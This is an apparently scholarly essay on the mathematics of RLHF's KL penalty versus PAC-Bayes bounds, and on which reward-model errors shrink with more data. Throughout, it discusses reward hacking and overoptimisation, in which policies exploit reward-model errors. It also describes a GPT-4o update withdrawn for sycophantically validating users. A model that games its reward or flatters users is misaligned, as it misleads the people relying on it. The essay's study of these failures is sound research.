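Published descriptions of the penalty often use terms from learning theory. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract that the KL term helps to "prevent overfitting", and in the introduction that it improves generalisation by keeping the policy from "overfitting the reward signal". "Overfitting" is a reasonable informal description of a policy exploiting its reward model, and they later explain the penalty as a remedy for reward hacking and drift. Their subject is how to compute the penalty's gradient correctly, so they claim no generalisation bound. But a reader who knows that KL terms control overfitting in PAC-Bayes theory could easily conclude that this one does the same.

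*Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces the KL penalty because a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives the penalty two purposes, to preserve the reference policy's existing knowledge and to reduce reward hacking.

Using PPO does not by itself give RLHF a PAC-Bayes guarantee. Gouverneur and colleagues write that PAC-Bayes bounds for bandits motivated methods that penalise divergence from a prior policy, and they give trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and PPO as examples. Their remark is only about where these methods came from.

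Gouverneur and colleagues prove a bound in which the policy KL is divided by the number of recorded decisions. That bound relies on reward estimates that are correct on average, which a reward model's scores need not be. PPO also restricts how much the policy changes in each update, separately from the RLHF penalty. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* explains that this restriction can be a KL penalty measured from the current policy π_t, whereas the RLHF penalty is measured from π_ref. The current policy already reflects earlier training data, while the bandit bound requires a prior policy that is independent of the data.

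In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting by calling it "a measurement/metric problem" rather than a generalisation problem. One of his examples is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model validated almost anything users told it. Part of the training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model did well on offline benchmarks, and users in a comparison test preferred it. Those users were a fresh sample, but their preferences had the same fault as the training signal. Some expert testers did notice that the model "felt off".

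The distinction is less clear one stage earlier, when the reward model is trained. Lambert also lists estimation error among the causes of overoptimisation, meaning that the reward model overfits the comparisons it trained on. This is an ordinary generalisation failure, and a PAC-Bayes bound could address it. But the KL in that bound would compare distributions over the reward model's weights. The policy KL does not measure this, so a small value does not show that the reward model learned well from its data.

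Liu and colleagues describe ProRL, a training method that periodically resets the reference policy. In PAC-Bayes, changing the prior after seeing the sample would invalidate the standard bound. The RLHF inequality holds for any reference policy, including one that depends on the training data, but after a reset, m and σ refer to errors on the new reference policy's responses. If the policy has already drifted toward overrated responses, m may be larger than before. The reset returns the KL to zero without removing that error.

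The generalisation bound of Tang and colleagues has separate terms for sampling error and reward-model error. The PAC-Bayes KL, which compares distributions over the policy's weights, appears only in the sampling-error terms, where it is divided by the number of evaluation prompts. The reward-model term multiplies the reward model's typical error on its training distribution by a factor that grows as the policy's outputs move away from that distribution. More prompts or responses do not shrink this term. The exact KL penalty cancels when Tang and colleagues compare the proxy objective with the true one, because both objectives contain it.

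The table below compares the PAC-Bayes term in its standard square-root form with the RLHF penalty, using the bound for errors with Gaussian-like tails.

| | KL term in PAC-Bayes | KL penalty in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions compared | Posterior Q and prior P, over hypotheses | Policy π and reference policy π_ref, over responses |
| Source of randomness | The draw of the sample | None in the bound; the reward model's errors are fixed |
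| Effect of n | KL is divided by 2n inside the square root | None; more prompts do not reduce m or σ |
| Demands on the starting distribution | P must not depend on the sample; a poor P loosens the bound but does not invalidate it | π_ref may depend on data; the limit is useful only if the reward model's errors are small on its responses |
| Quantity bounded | True loss minus sample loss, for the loss the learner recorded | Average overestimate, E_π[r̂ − r*] |
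| Limit at 20 nats | 0.038 at n = 10,000 and 0.004 at n = 1,000,000, with δ = 0.05 | 0.63 at any n, with m = 0 and σ = 0.1 |

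## When the two divergences are the same number and when they are not

A PAC-Bayes hypothesis is usually a predictor, such as one setting of a network's weights, but the proof only requires each hypothesis to have a loss on every case. A single response to a prompt can therefore be a hypothesis. A policy's distribution over responses is then a distribution over hypotheses, so for one prompt the policy KL and the PAC-Bayes KL are the same number.

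### Responses as hypotheses

In an example with one prompt x, the reference policy π_ref(·|x) is the prior P and the trained policy π(·|x) is the posterior Q. A developer draws n raters at random from a large population, and each rater gives every possible response a score between 0 and 1. Raters disagree, but the population's average score for each response equals its true reward r*. The proxy reward r̂ is the average of the n raters' scores, so it differs from r* only because of which raters the developer drew.

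The raters are the cases in the sample, and the loss of a response on one rater is 1 minus that rater's score. If the developer fixed π_ref before collecting the scores, the square-root PAC-Bayes bound becomes a lower bound on the true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − √( [KL(π‖π_ref) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) ).

The bound holds for every policy at once, so it also holds for a policy trained to score as well as possible on r̂. One might have hoped for this guarantee from RLHF in general.

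Catoni's linear version of the bound also reproduces the RLHF objective for this prompt, with β = 1/λ, which gives a principled way to choose β. If a developer expects the trained policy to end up about 5 nats from the reference policy, and δ = 0.05, the λ that balances the two terms is about 80 for 100 raters (β = 0.0125) and 800 for 10,000 raters (β = 0.00125). More raters justify a weaker penalty because they make high scores less likely to be due to luck.

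Flynn and colleagues use the same construction in their survey of bandit problems. Each hypothesis is a fixed action, so the prior and posterior are stochastic policies. When the prior is the policy that collected the data, the bound leads to an objective that subtracts a KL penalty from an estimate of the reward. Their example has no contexts, which corresponds to having a single prompt.

A bandit learner, which sees rewards only for the actions it takes, corrects for the missing ones by dividing each recorded reward by the probability of the action that earned it. This weakens the bound, because the allowance for sampling error grows by a factor of 1/ε if those probabilities can be as low as ε. In the sky example, the reference policy writes the essay with probability 0.1. If 10,000 raters each score one response drawn from that policy, the allowance for the shift of 0.54 nats is 0.21,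 compared with 0.021 if every rater scores all three responses. A real language model gives most individual responses tiny probabilities, so the factor would be enormous.

### A bias that all the raters share

Now suppose that the raters tend to prefer confident answers. The population's average score for response y is r*(y) + b(y), where b(y) is a bias that the raters have in common. The policy's average overestimate splits into two parts:

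E_π[r̂ − r*] = E_π[r̂ − (r* + b)] + E_π[b].

The first part is noise, the difference between the n raters and the population they came from. The PAC-Bayes bound limits it. The second part is the average bias on the policy's responses. The bound for fixed errors, m + σ√(2·KL), limits it, where m and σ now describe the bias under the reference policy. The allowances below are for a policy KL of 5 nats, with δ = 0.05, m = 0 and σ = 0.1.

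| Raters | Allowance for noise | Allowance for bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Both allowances use the same KL divergence of 5 nats, but only the allowance for noise divides it by n. With more than about 50 raters, the allowance for bias is larger.

In the sky example, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 had a policy KL of 1.05 nats, an average proxy reward of 0.82 and an average true reward of 0.51. If the scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 were averages over 10,000 raters, the PAC-Bayes bound would guarantee that the whole population of raters would give this policy's responses an average score of at least 0.80. That is correct for the ratings, but it is 0.29 higher than the average true reward. So even when the two divergences are equal, the PAC-Bayes guarantee extends to the true reward only if the raters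 are right on average.

The construction also makes real reward models look better than they are. They predict scores for responses that nobody has rated, rather than averaging n scores for each response, so even their chance errors may not shrink at the rate in the table.

### Many prompts

A hypothesis must have a loss on every case, so when there are many prompts, it has to be a map that assigns one fixed response to each prompt, rather than a single response. With three possible responses to each of 1,000 prompts, there are 3^1000 such maps.

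To turn a policy into a distribution over maps, one can draw a response for each prompt independently. The probability of a map is then the product of the probabilities of its responses, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_x KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)).

The policy KL is the average over prompts of the policy's divergence from the reference on each prompt, while the PAC-Bayes KL is the total. If the policy is 5 nats from the reference on each of 1,000 prompts, the policy KL is 5 nats and the PAC-Bayes KL is 5,000.

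Using the average instead of the total would make the bound far too optimistic. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, each consisting of a prompt drawn at random from the 1,000 and a rater who scores all the responses to it. With δ = 0.05, the total of 5,000 nats gives the correct allowance for noise, 0.50, while the average of 5 nats gives 0.026. The larger figure makes sense because each prompt has only about ten ratings, and the policy can exploit lucky scores on each prompt separately. Five nats for ten ratings is the same ratio as 5,000 nats for 10,000 cases.

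If there are infinitely many prompts and the policy differs from the reference by 5 nats on each one, the total divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This is reasonable, because a learner that treats every prompt as a separate problem has learned nothing about prompts it has not seen.

However, the total depends on drawing the responses independently. Suppose the reference policy gives a long answer to any prompt with probability 0.1, and the trained policy always gives a long answer. The divergence is 2.30 nats on every prompt, so with independent draws the PAC-Bayes KL for 1,000 prompts is about 2,300 nats. If the developer had instead chosen a prior that picks a style once and uses it for every prompt, long answers everywhere would have probability 0.1, and the PAC-Bayes KL would be only 2.30 nats. On any single prompt, both priors give the same probabilities as the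 reference policy. The PAC-Bayes KL therefore cannot be calculated from π and π_ref alone, because it also depends on how the prior links the responses to different prompts.

### Decision rules in offline bandits

Researchers on contextual bandits have used maps of this kind since well before RLHF. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before it chooses each action. In the offline version, it learns from an earlier system's records. A streaming service, for example, might have logs of its viewers, the films it recommended to them and whether they watched. The policy that made those recommendations is the logging policy, and the aim is to find a better one without trying it on viewers first.

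*PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits* (Seldin, Auer and colleagues, 2011) proves a bound whose complexity term grows with the number of contexts, N, but only to the extent that the policy uses them. The paper treats a policy as a distribution over decision rules, each of which assigns one action to every context. The main part of the complexity term is N times the average divergence between the policy's choices in one context and its overall choices. With 100 contexts and 20 actions, as in the paper's experiment, this part can reach 300 nats for a policy that makes full use of the context, and it is zero for a policy that ignores it. A further part of about 152 nats remains in either case. As in the example of long answers, the complexity term is smaller for a policy that behaves similarly across contexts.

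Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023) prove in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* that any policy is a mixture of deterministic decision rules. The policy's expected reward is then the average of the rules' expected rewards, the kind of average that PAC-Bayes bounds cover. Their proof builds this mixture by drawing an action for each context independently, and the KL for that particular mixture adds up over contexts.

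London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, get a mixture with a smaller KL by building the rules from weights. Each rule computes a score for every action from the weights w and the context, adds a random number to each score, and picks the action with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a standard Gumbel distribution, the chosen action follows a softmax policy, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The prior and posterior use the same distribution of random numbers, so the KL between them is just the KL between their weight distributions.

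London and Sandler use a Gaussian prior over the weights, centred on the logging policy's weights, μ₀, and a Gaussian posterior centred on new weights, μ. If both have standard deviation σ₀ in every direction, the PAC-Bayes KL is ‖μ − μ₀‖²/(2σ₀²). The prior is valid because the logging policy existed before the logs.

This KL depends heavily on details that barely affect the outputs. Moving the weights a distance of 1 adds 0.5 nats when σ₀ = 1 and 50 nats when σ₀ = 0.1. With a million weights, making the posterior half as wide as the prior adds about 318,000 nats, even if its centre has not moved.

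London and Sandler compare their penalty with the one in TRPO, which limits the divergence between action probabilities. For softmax policies, they show that this divergence is at most 2B‖w − w₀‖, where w and w₀ are the two policies' weights and B is the largest possible length of the feature vector that describes a context and an action. They conclude that keeping the weights close has much the same effect as TRPO. But the inequality gives only an upper bound, so policies with distant weights can still have similar action probabilities.

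*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) also uses PAC-Bayes analysis to derive learning objectives for logged data with very many possible actions. In all this work, the logs contain actual outcomes, such as whether a viewer watched the film. If those outcomes are what the designers care about, the bound has to cover only sampling error.

### Distributions over weights

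For a language model, a PAC-Bayes bound would normally use distributions over weights too. Let π_w be the policy with weights w. Drawing w from Q and then a response from π_w gives an averaged policy, π_Q(y|x) = E_{w∼Q}[π_w(y|x)], and the prior gives π_P in the same way. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates the two levels: for every prompt,

KL(π_Q(·|x)‖π_P(·|x)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

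To see why, consider the pair (w, y), the weights together with the response they produce. Once w is known, y has the same distribution whether w came from Q or from P. The divergence between the two distributions of the pair is therefore exactly KL(Q‖P). Splitting the same divergence in the other order, response first, gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(π_Q‖π_P) + E_{y∼π_Q}[ KL(Q(w|y)‖P(w|y)) ].

The last term is never negative, and the inequality follows. It holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts.

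The inequality concerns divergence from π_P, but the policy KL measures divergence from π_ref, so the inequality does not show that the policy KL is at most the PAC-Bayes KL. The two policies can differ even when the prior is centred on the reference model's weights, because averaging the model's output probabilities over weights is not the same as using the average weights. London and Sandler note that the policy induced by their prior "may not correspond to the actual logging policy". For example, suppose a model with one weight, w, gives a confident answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and the reference weight of −2.2 makes this probability 0.10. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on −2.2 with a standard deviation of 1, the averaged probability is about 0.13.

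Sakhi and colleagues present the prior as the logging policy, but in their experiments the logging policy is a softmax and the prior is a Gaussian centered on the softmax's parameters. These generally define different policies. The PAC-Bayes bound is still valid, but KL(Q‖P) does not limit how far the learned policy is from the logging policy.

A narrower prior brings π_P closer to π_ref. London and Sandler show that the averaged probability of any action lies between e^(−σ₀²B²/2) and e^(2σ₀²B²) times its probability under the central weights, and both factors approach 1 as σ₀ shrinks. But a narrower prior also increases the KL for any given movement of the weights. They point out that if σ₀² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the KL grows in proportion to n and the bound becomes vacuous. A prior that puts all its probability on the reference weights gives π_P = π_ref, but every posterior that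 puts any probability on other weights then has infinite KL.

### Distant weights with identical outputs, and the reverse

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged but can move the weights far from their old values. Suppose the swap changes 1,000 weights by 0.1 each. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with standard deviation 0.01, centred on the old and new weights respectively, the PAC-Bayes KL is 50,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous at n = 10,000. The averaged policies π_Q and π_P are still identical, because the random variation is the same for every weight and reordering the units does not affect it. A large PAC-Bayes KL therefore does not show that a model has moved away from the reference policy's behaviour.

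The policy KL can also be much larger than the PAC-Bayes KL. Suppose an adapter, a small component added to a frozen language model to modify its outputs, is controlled by a single 8-bit number. It then has 256 possible settings, all fixed before anyone collects the sample, and one of them leaves the model unchanged. If the prior is uniform over the settings and the posterior puts all its probability on the setting the developer chooses, the PAC-Bayes KL is ln 256, or about 5.5 nats, whichever setting that is. But one of the settings might make the model answer every prompt with a response that π_ref would write with probability e^(−100). If the developer chooses that setting, the policy KL is 100 nats.

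This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The divergence from π_ref is large, but the averaged prior policy π_P mixes all 256 settings, so it gives that strange response a probability of at least 1/256, and the divergence from π_P is at most ln 256 ≈ 5.5 nats.

If the developer tests the settings on 10,000 prompts with a reward model, the PAC-Bayes allowance for sampling error is 0.026 at δ = 0.05, so the developer can estimate the average proxy reward on future prompts quite precisely. The bound on the gap between proxy and true reward depends on the policy's KL from π_ref. With m = 0 and σ = 0.1, a KL of 100 nats allows an overestimate of up to 1.41, which is more than the whole reward scale. Using 5.5 nats in the same formula gives 0.33, but this is justified only if m and σ describe the reward model's errors under π_P. The developer would then have to know how wrong the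 reward model is on the outputs of all 256 settings.

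## Which reward-model errors shrink with more data

The bound m + σ√(2·KL) takes the reward model's errors as given. Developers can reduce m and σ by collecting more comparisons, but only where the errors come from having too few. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an open research question which types of error cause the failures that developers see. One argument for keeping PAC-Bayes and RLHF apart assumes that reward-model errors are mostly systematic, so that more data would not help, and that assumption needs checking.

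### Five sources of error

In the table below, "data of the same kind" means more comparisons by the same pool of labellers, of responses from the same models.

| Source of error | Does more data of the same kind remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers' random slips and disagreements | Yes, apart from a general shrinking of reward differences | Several labels for each pair |
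| Too few comparisons | Yes | A better starting model |
| A reward model that cannot express the true reward | No | A larger or different model |
| Biases that the labellers share | No | Other labellers, experts or checks against facts |
| Policy responses unlike the training responses | Only as fast as such responses turn up in the data | Comparisons of the current policy's responses |

More data averages out the random variation caused by labelling slips, but not the bias they introduce. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer response A to response B, but labellers click the wrong button 10% of the time. The recorded preference for A is then 82% on average. With more comparisons, the estimate gets closer to 82%, not 90%, so the reward difference, which is the log odds of the preference, approaches 1.5 instead of 2.2. This is fairly harmless if slips are equally common across all comparisons, because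 they then shrink reward differences without reversing any of them.

More comparisons do not correct systematic errors. A reward model that reads only the first 1,000 tokens of a response cannot penalise a later mistake, and one trained on the judgements of labellers who reward empty confidence cannot learn to penalise that confidence. The error in the last row of the table is harder to classify, because more data might eventually correct it, but only after an impractically long time.

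### How chance errors become fixed

Suppose 60% of all potential labellers prefer A to B. If 25 of them, chosen at random, compare the two, there is about a 15% chance that most will pick B. With 400 labellers, the chance is below 1 in 10,000. A reward model trained on a sample in which most picked B may score B above A, and it will repeat that error for every policy trained against it.

This error depends on the number of comparisons, M, and not on the number of prompts, n. A developer who scores ten times as many responses with the same reward model gets the same ranking of A and B each time, even though that ranking originally arose by chance.

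### Sampling, reward shift and KL clipping

Tang and colleagues separate these effects in a bound on the gap between a score the developer can compute and the one the developer wants to know. To compute the first, the developer takes n prompts, samples k responses to each from the policy, and averages the proxy reward minus βℓ_τ. Here ℓ_τ is the log-ratio ℓ = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] clipped to lie between −τ and τ. Many implementations clip ℓ so that a few extreme values do not dominate. The second score is the population average of the true reward minus β times the unclipped log-ratio. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1.

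The gap between the first number and the second is at most the sum of three errors. The sampling error comes from replacing the finite sample with the whole population, the reward-shift error from replacing r̂ with r*, and the KL-clipping error from replacing ℓ_τ with ℓ.

Their Theorem 2 bounds each part for policies whose weights θ come from a posterior Q. The prior P must not depend on the evaluation prompts or responses. Let A = [KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)]/(2n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the following limits hold together for every Q that meets the theorem's conditions:

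- Sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) · (√A + √(A/k))
- Reward-shift error: E_Q[C(θ)] · √L_train
- KL-clipping error: β · E_Q E_π[ |ℓ − ℓ_τ| ]

L_train is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of prompts and responses that it trained on, and C(θ) is the coverage coefficient, defined below. The factor 1 + 2βτ is the width of the range in which each response's reward minus penalty can fall. (The logarithm lacks the √n in Maurer's bound; including it would change the numbers below only slightly.)

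The PAC-Bayes KL appears only in the sampling error. For β = 0.05, τ = 10, k = 4, δ = 0.05 and a KL(Q‖P) of 20 nats, the sampling error is at most 0.11 with 10,000 prompts and 0.011 with a million. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.05 and the coverage coefficient is 10, the reward-shift error is at most 0.5 with either number of prompts.

The KL-clipping error does not shrink with n either, but the developer controls it through the threshold τ. Raising τ clips fewer responses but widens the range that the sampling error depends on. Tang and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the best threshold clips a smaller fraction of responses as the evaluation sample grows. With the values above, that fraction is about 4% for 10,000 prompts and 0.4% for a million. The clipping error comes from how the developer computes the penalty, so it would exist even with a perfect reward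 model.

The theorem does not show how much of the reward model's error is systematic, because L_train combines systematic and random error. If we trained the reward model many times, each time on a new set of M comparisons, its mean squared error on any one response would be the square of its average error plus the variance around that average. Increasing M reduces the variance and removes any part of the average error caused by having too few comparisons.

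Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.05, and the part of the squared error due to chance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, M. If all the error is due to chance, ten times as many comparisons reduce it to 0.016. If half the squared error is systematic, they reduce it only to 0.037. With a coverage coefficient of 10, the reward-shift limit falls from 0.5 to 0.16 in the first case and to 0.37 in the second. Tang and colleagues expect more preference data to help but do not derive a rate in terms of the number of labels.

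### The coverage coefficient

Let D_train be the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model trained, and D_θ the distribution that the policy produces. Write w = D_θ/D_train for the ratio of their probabilities. The coverage coefficient is the root mean square of w under the training distribution:

C(θ) = √( E_train[w²] ) = √( 1 + χ²(D_θ‖D_train) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² under D_train. If the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the training data, C is 1.

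The bound on the reward-shift error takes two lines to derive. The average error on the policy's responses, E_θ[e], equals E_train[w·e], because weighting each training case by w turns one distribution into the other. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

|E_train[w·e]| ≤ √( E_train[w²] ) · √( E_train[e²] ) = C(θ) · √L_train.

In the sky example, the probabilities shift from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses, the coefficient for this shift is 1.67. Multiplying it by the root-mean-square error of 0.24 gives a bound of 0.40 on the average overestimate, which is actually 0.22.

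The coefficient can be far larger when the policy favors a response that the reference policy rarely writes. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 1 and is exactly right about all others. If the reference policy writes that response with probability one in a million, the root-mean-square error is only √(10⁻⁶), or 0.001. A policy that always writes this response has a coverage coefficient of 1,000. The product of the error and the coefficient is 1, which equals the average overestimate under this policy. Its policy KL is ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats.

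A test set would probably miss the fault. If developers check the reward model on 10,000 new comparisons, each between two responses from the reference policy, there is about a 2% chance that the overrated response appears. They would need about a million responses to expect to see it once. More data of the same kind would eventually correct this error, so it is not systematic in the strict sense, but no feasible amount would help for a response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰.

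The example also shows that σ in the earlier bound can be much larger than the typical size of the error. An error that equals 1 with probability one in a million, and 0 otherwise, satisfies the Gaussian-like tail condition only if σ is at least 0.19, which is 190 times its root mean square. With σ = 0.19 and a KL of 13.8 nats, σ√(2·KL) is again 1.

By Jensen's inequality, the coefficient C is at least e^(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of D_θ from D_train. This equals the policy KL if the compared responses came from the reference policy and the prompts have the same distribution. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the bound on the reward-shift error exceeds 1, and becomes vacuous, by the time the KL reaches 6 nats. Rare responses can make C large even when the KL is small, which is one argument for penalising χ² divergence instead.

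Prompts can shift too, and the KL penalty does not measure this shift. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in prompts and another for the change in the policy. Suppose 1% of the labelled prompts are about programming, compared with 25% of users' prompts, and the prompts don't otherwise differ. The prompt coefficient is then 2.6, even for a policy identical to the reference.

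### Experiments with an artificial true reward

Gao and colleagues studied a setting without rater bias or label noise. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters was used in place of the true reward, and the response it scored higher was always labeled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Any errors in the proxy models had to come from limited data, the limits of the models themselves or unfamiliar responses.

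Overoptimisation still occurred. The gold score in best-of-n sampling followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the policy KL. This curve rises and then falls. In reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b·ln d). The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to about 6 nats and then correctly predicted the result at about 10 nats.

The fall in the gold score indicates that the proxy's error was not just independent Gaussian noise, which would have let the gold score keep rising. Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mainly from responses outside the reward model's training distribution. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell less.

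More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores. In one check, training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, so the gain came from the additional data rather than the extra training steps.

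The KL penalty did not bring the same improvement, because changing its coefficient did not change the gold score at any given policy KL. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

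Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses can reduce the error in the last row of the table of error sources. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a retrained reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k. They predicted this from their fitted curve and did not run the experiment.

Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of M more closely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that optimisation reached on 128 new prompts. This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain there. A curve proportional to √M fitted much worse, explaining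 80.3%.

Their theory explains the slow growth. Suppose true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation s, and every response is relevant to every prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. The policy's average gain is therefore at most s√(2·ln(1 + 2M)), however far it moves from the reference. This bound is 3.8s for 600 comparisons and 5.2s for 300,000.

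Aouad and colleagues also drew the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the difference in gold scores. This made 33.6% of the labels differ from the noiseless ones. The peak still grew with M in much the same way, though the fit was a little worse. The proxies therefore still learned from the randomly drawn labels, but more slowly.

A step in one of their proofs shows that too little data need not make the proxy reward overestimate the true reward. If the proxy reward of each response is its expected true reward given the comparisons, then the average proxy reward of any policy based on those comparisons equals its average true reward. Such a proxy scores a response close to the average when there is little evidence about it. Chance errors then limit how much the policy can improve, but they do not make its score misleading. This requires a correct model of how the labels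 depend on the true reward, and the overestimate returns if the model omits a bias that the labellers share.

In both sets of experiments, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. The results show that overoptimisation can occur without systematic rater bias, but they don't measure how much such bias adds in practice.

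### Where reward models disagree

Researchers can't observe the true reward behind real human judgements, but they can train several reward models and see where they differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each with five further seeds.

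The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data. For summaries of online posts, the largest models agreed with the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate outputs, they chose differently more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

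On the summarisation task, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the reference policy's outputs 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models raised the win rate to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining run and to 90% when they came from five different runs. But some errors appeared in all the members of an ensemble. After an assistant was trained for helpfulness, roughly 50% of its answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. This happened with the ensemble and with most of its members. Summaries doubled in length under an ensemble trained for summary quality.

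Members of an ensemble can share chance errors as well as systematic ones, so whether they agree does not reliably separate the two. For the helpfulness and summarisation tasks, all the members learned from the same comparisons. If those comparisons happened to favour lists, every member could pick up the same chance error. The members may also extrapolate in the same wrong way to unfamiliar responses, which Eisenstein and colleagues suggest as the reason for the shared failures.

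Newer rules for combining ensembles have the same limitation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward from the spread of the members' scores r:

r̃ = −β · ln E[e^(−r/β)].

The cautious reward approaches the mean score when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 0.9 and two give it 0.2. The mean is 0.76, but the cautious reward at β = 0.1 is 0.36, so the two low scores have a strong effect. If all ten models give the response 0.9 and its true reward is 0.3, however, the cautious reward is 0.9 for every β.

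Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They trained the policy against the first model and used the second only for measurement. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second.

We can write the two proxy rewards as r* + b + ε₁ and r* + b + ε₂, where b is the error that reward models of this kind share on average, and ε₁ and ε₂ depend on which comparisons each model saw. The average gap between the two scores on the policy's responses is E_π[ε₁ − ε₂]. The policy never trained against the second model, so ε₂ does not tend to be high on its responses, and the gap estimates how much the first model overestimates reward because of the particular comparisons in its half of the data. The shared error b cancels, however large it is.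 Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two models also shared their pretraining data, so the gap may understate the problem.

### Biases measured in 2026

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. It used questions with known answers, so some errors could be found without asking more raters. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong answers by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt.

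The length bias varied more between models. The researchers had each model choose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise or long. The oldest model chose correctly more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose correctly more often when it was concise. The direction of this error seems to depend on the kind of training data, so adding more of the same kind would be a poor way to fix it.

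These results suggest that systematic error is not limited to early reward models. But Fein and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons, so they did not show that the penalty for doubt would persist with more data. Three of the five models also came from the same training pipeline, so agreement among the five is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

They also reduced the biases on length and doubt without new preference training. They computed the average difference between a reward model's internal activations on hesitant and direct answers, then removed that component from the activations before the model scored an answer. This did not work well for flattery or a preference for the style of particular language models. Some errors that more comparisons would not remove may therefore have a simple fix.

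In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data. They trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both, and had them score single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

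The gap between the two models narrowed as the number of comparisons rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and they came close together only at roughly 100,000. In a single training run on a fixed set of 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. As in Gao and colleagues' check, adding new comparisons helped, but training longer on the same ones past that point did not.

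Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, remained different from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair, built by other researchers on Llama and Gemma, still differed clearly after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves features of the original language model. The experiment measures disagreement, not error, since two models can agree and both be wrong. But it shows that an error may look like a stable bias at 50,000 comparisons and largely disappear at 100,000.

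### What held-out prompts can reveal

New prompts reveal overfitting, but they don't reveal a fixed error in the reward model if that same model does the scoring. To detect that error, developers have to use a different judge as well as new prompts.

How much we can learn from a new judge depends on what it shares with the old one. The figures below are invented and describe one policy. Every row after the first assumes enough responses to make sampling error negligible.

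| Who scores the policy's responses | Average score | What the drop from the previous row exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model, on training prompts | 0.82 | |
| The same reward model, on new prompts | 0.80 | Overfitting to the training prompts |
| A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons from the same labellers | 0.72 | Chance errors in the first set of comparisons |
| The labellers themselves | 0.63 | Errors that both reward models share |
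| The true reward | 0.51 | Biases that the labellers share |

Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a language model that had not seen those data. With the language model, the more independent judge, they found more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse.

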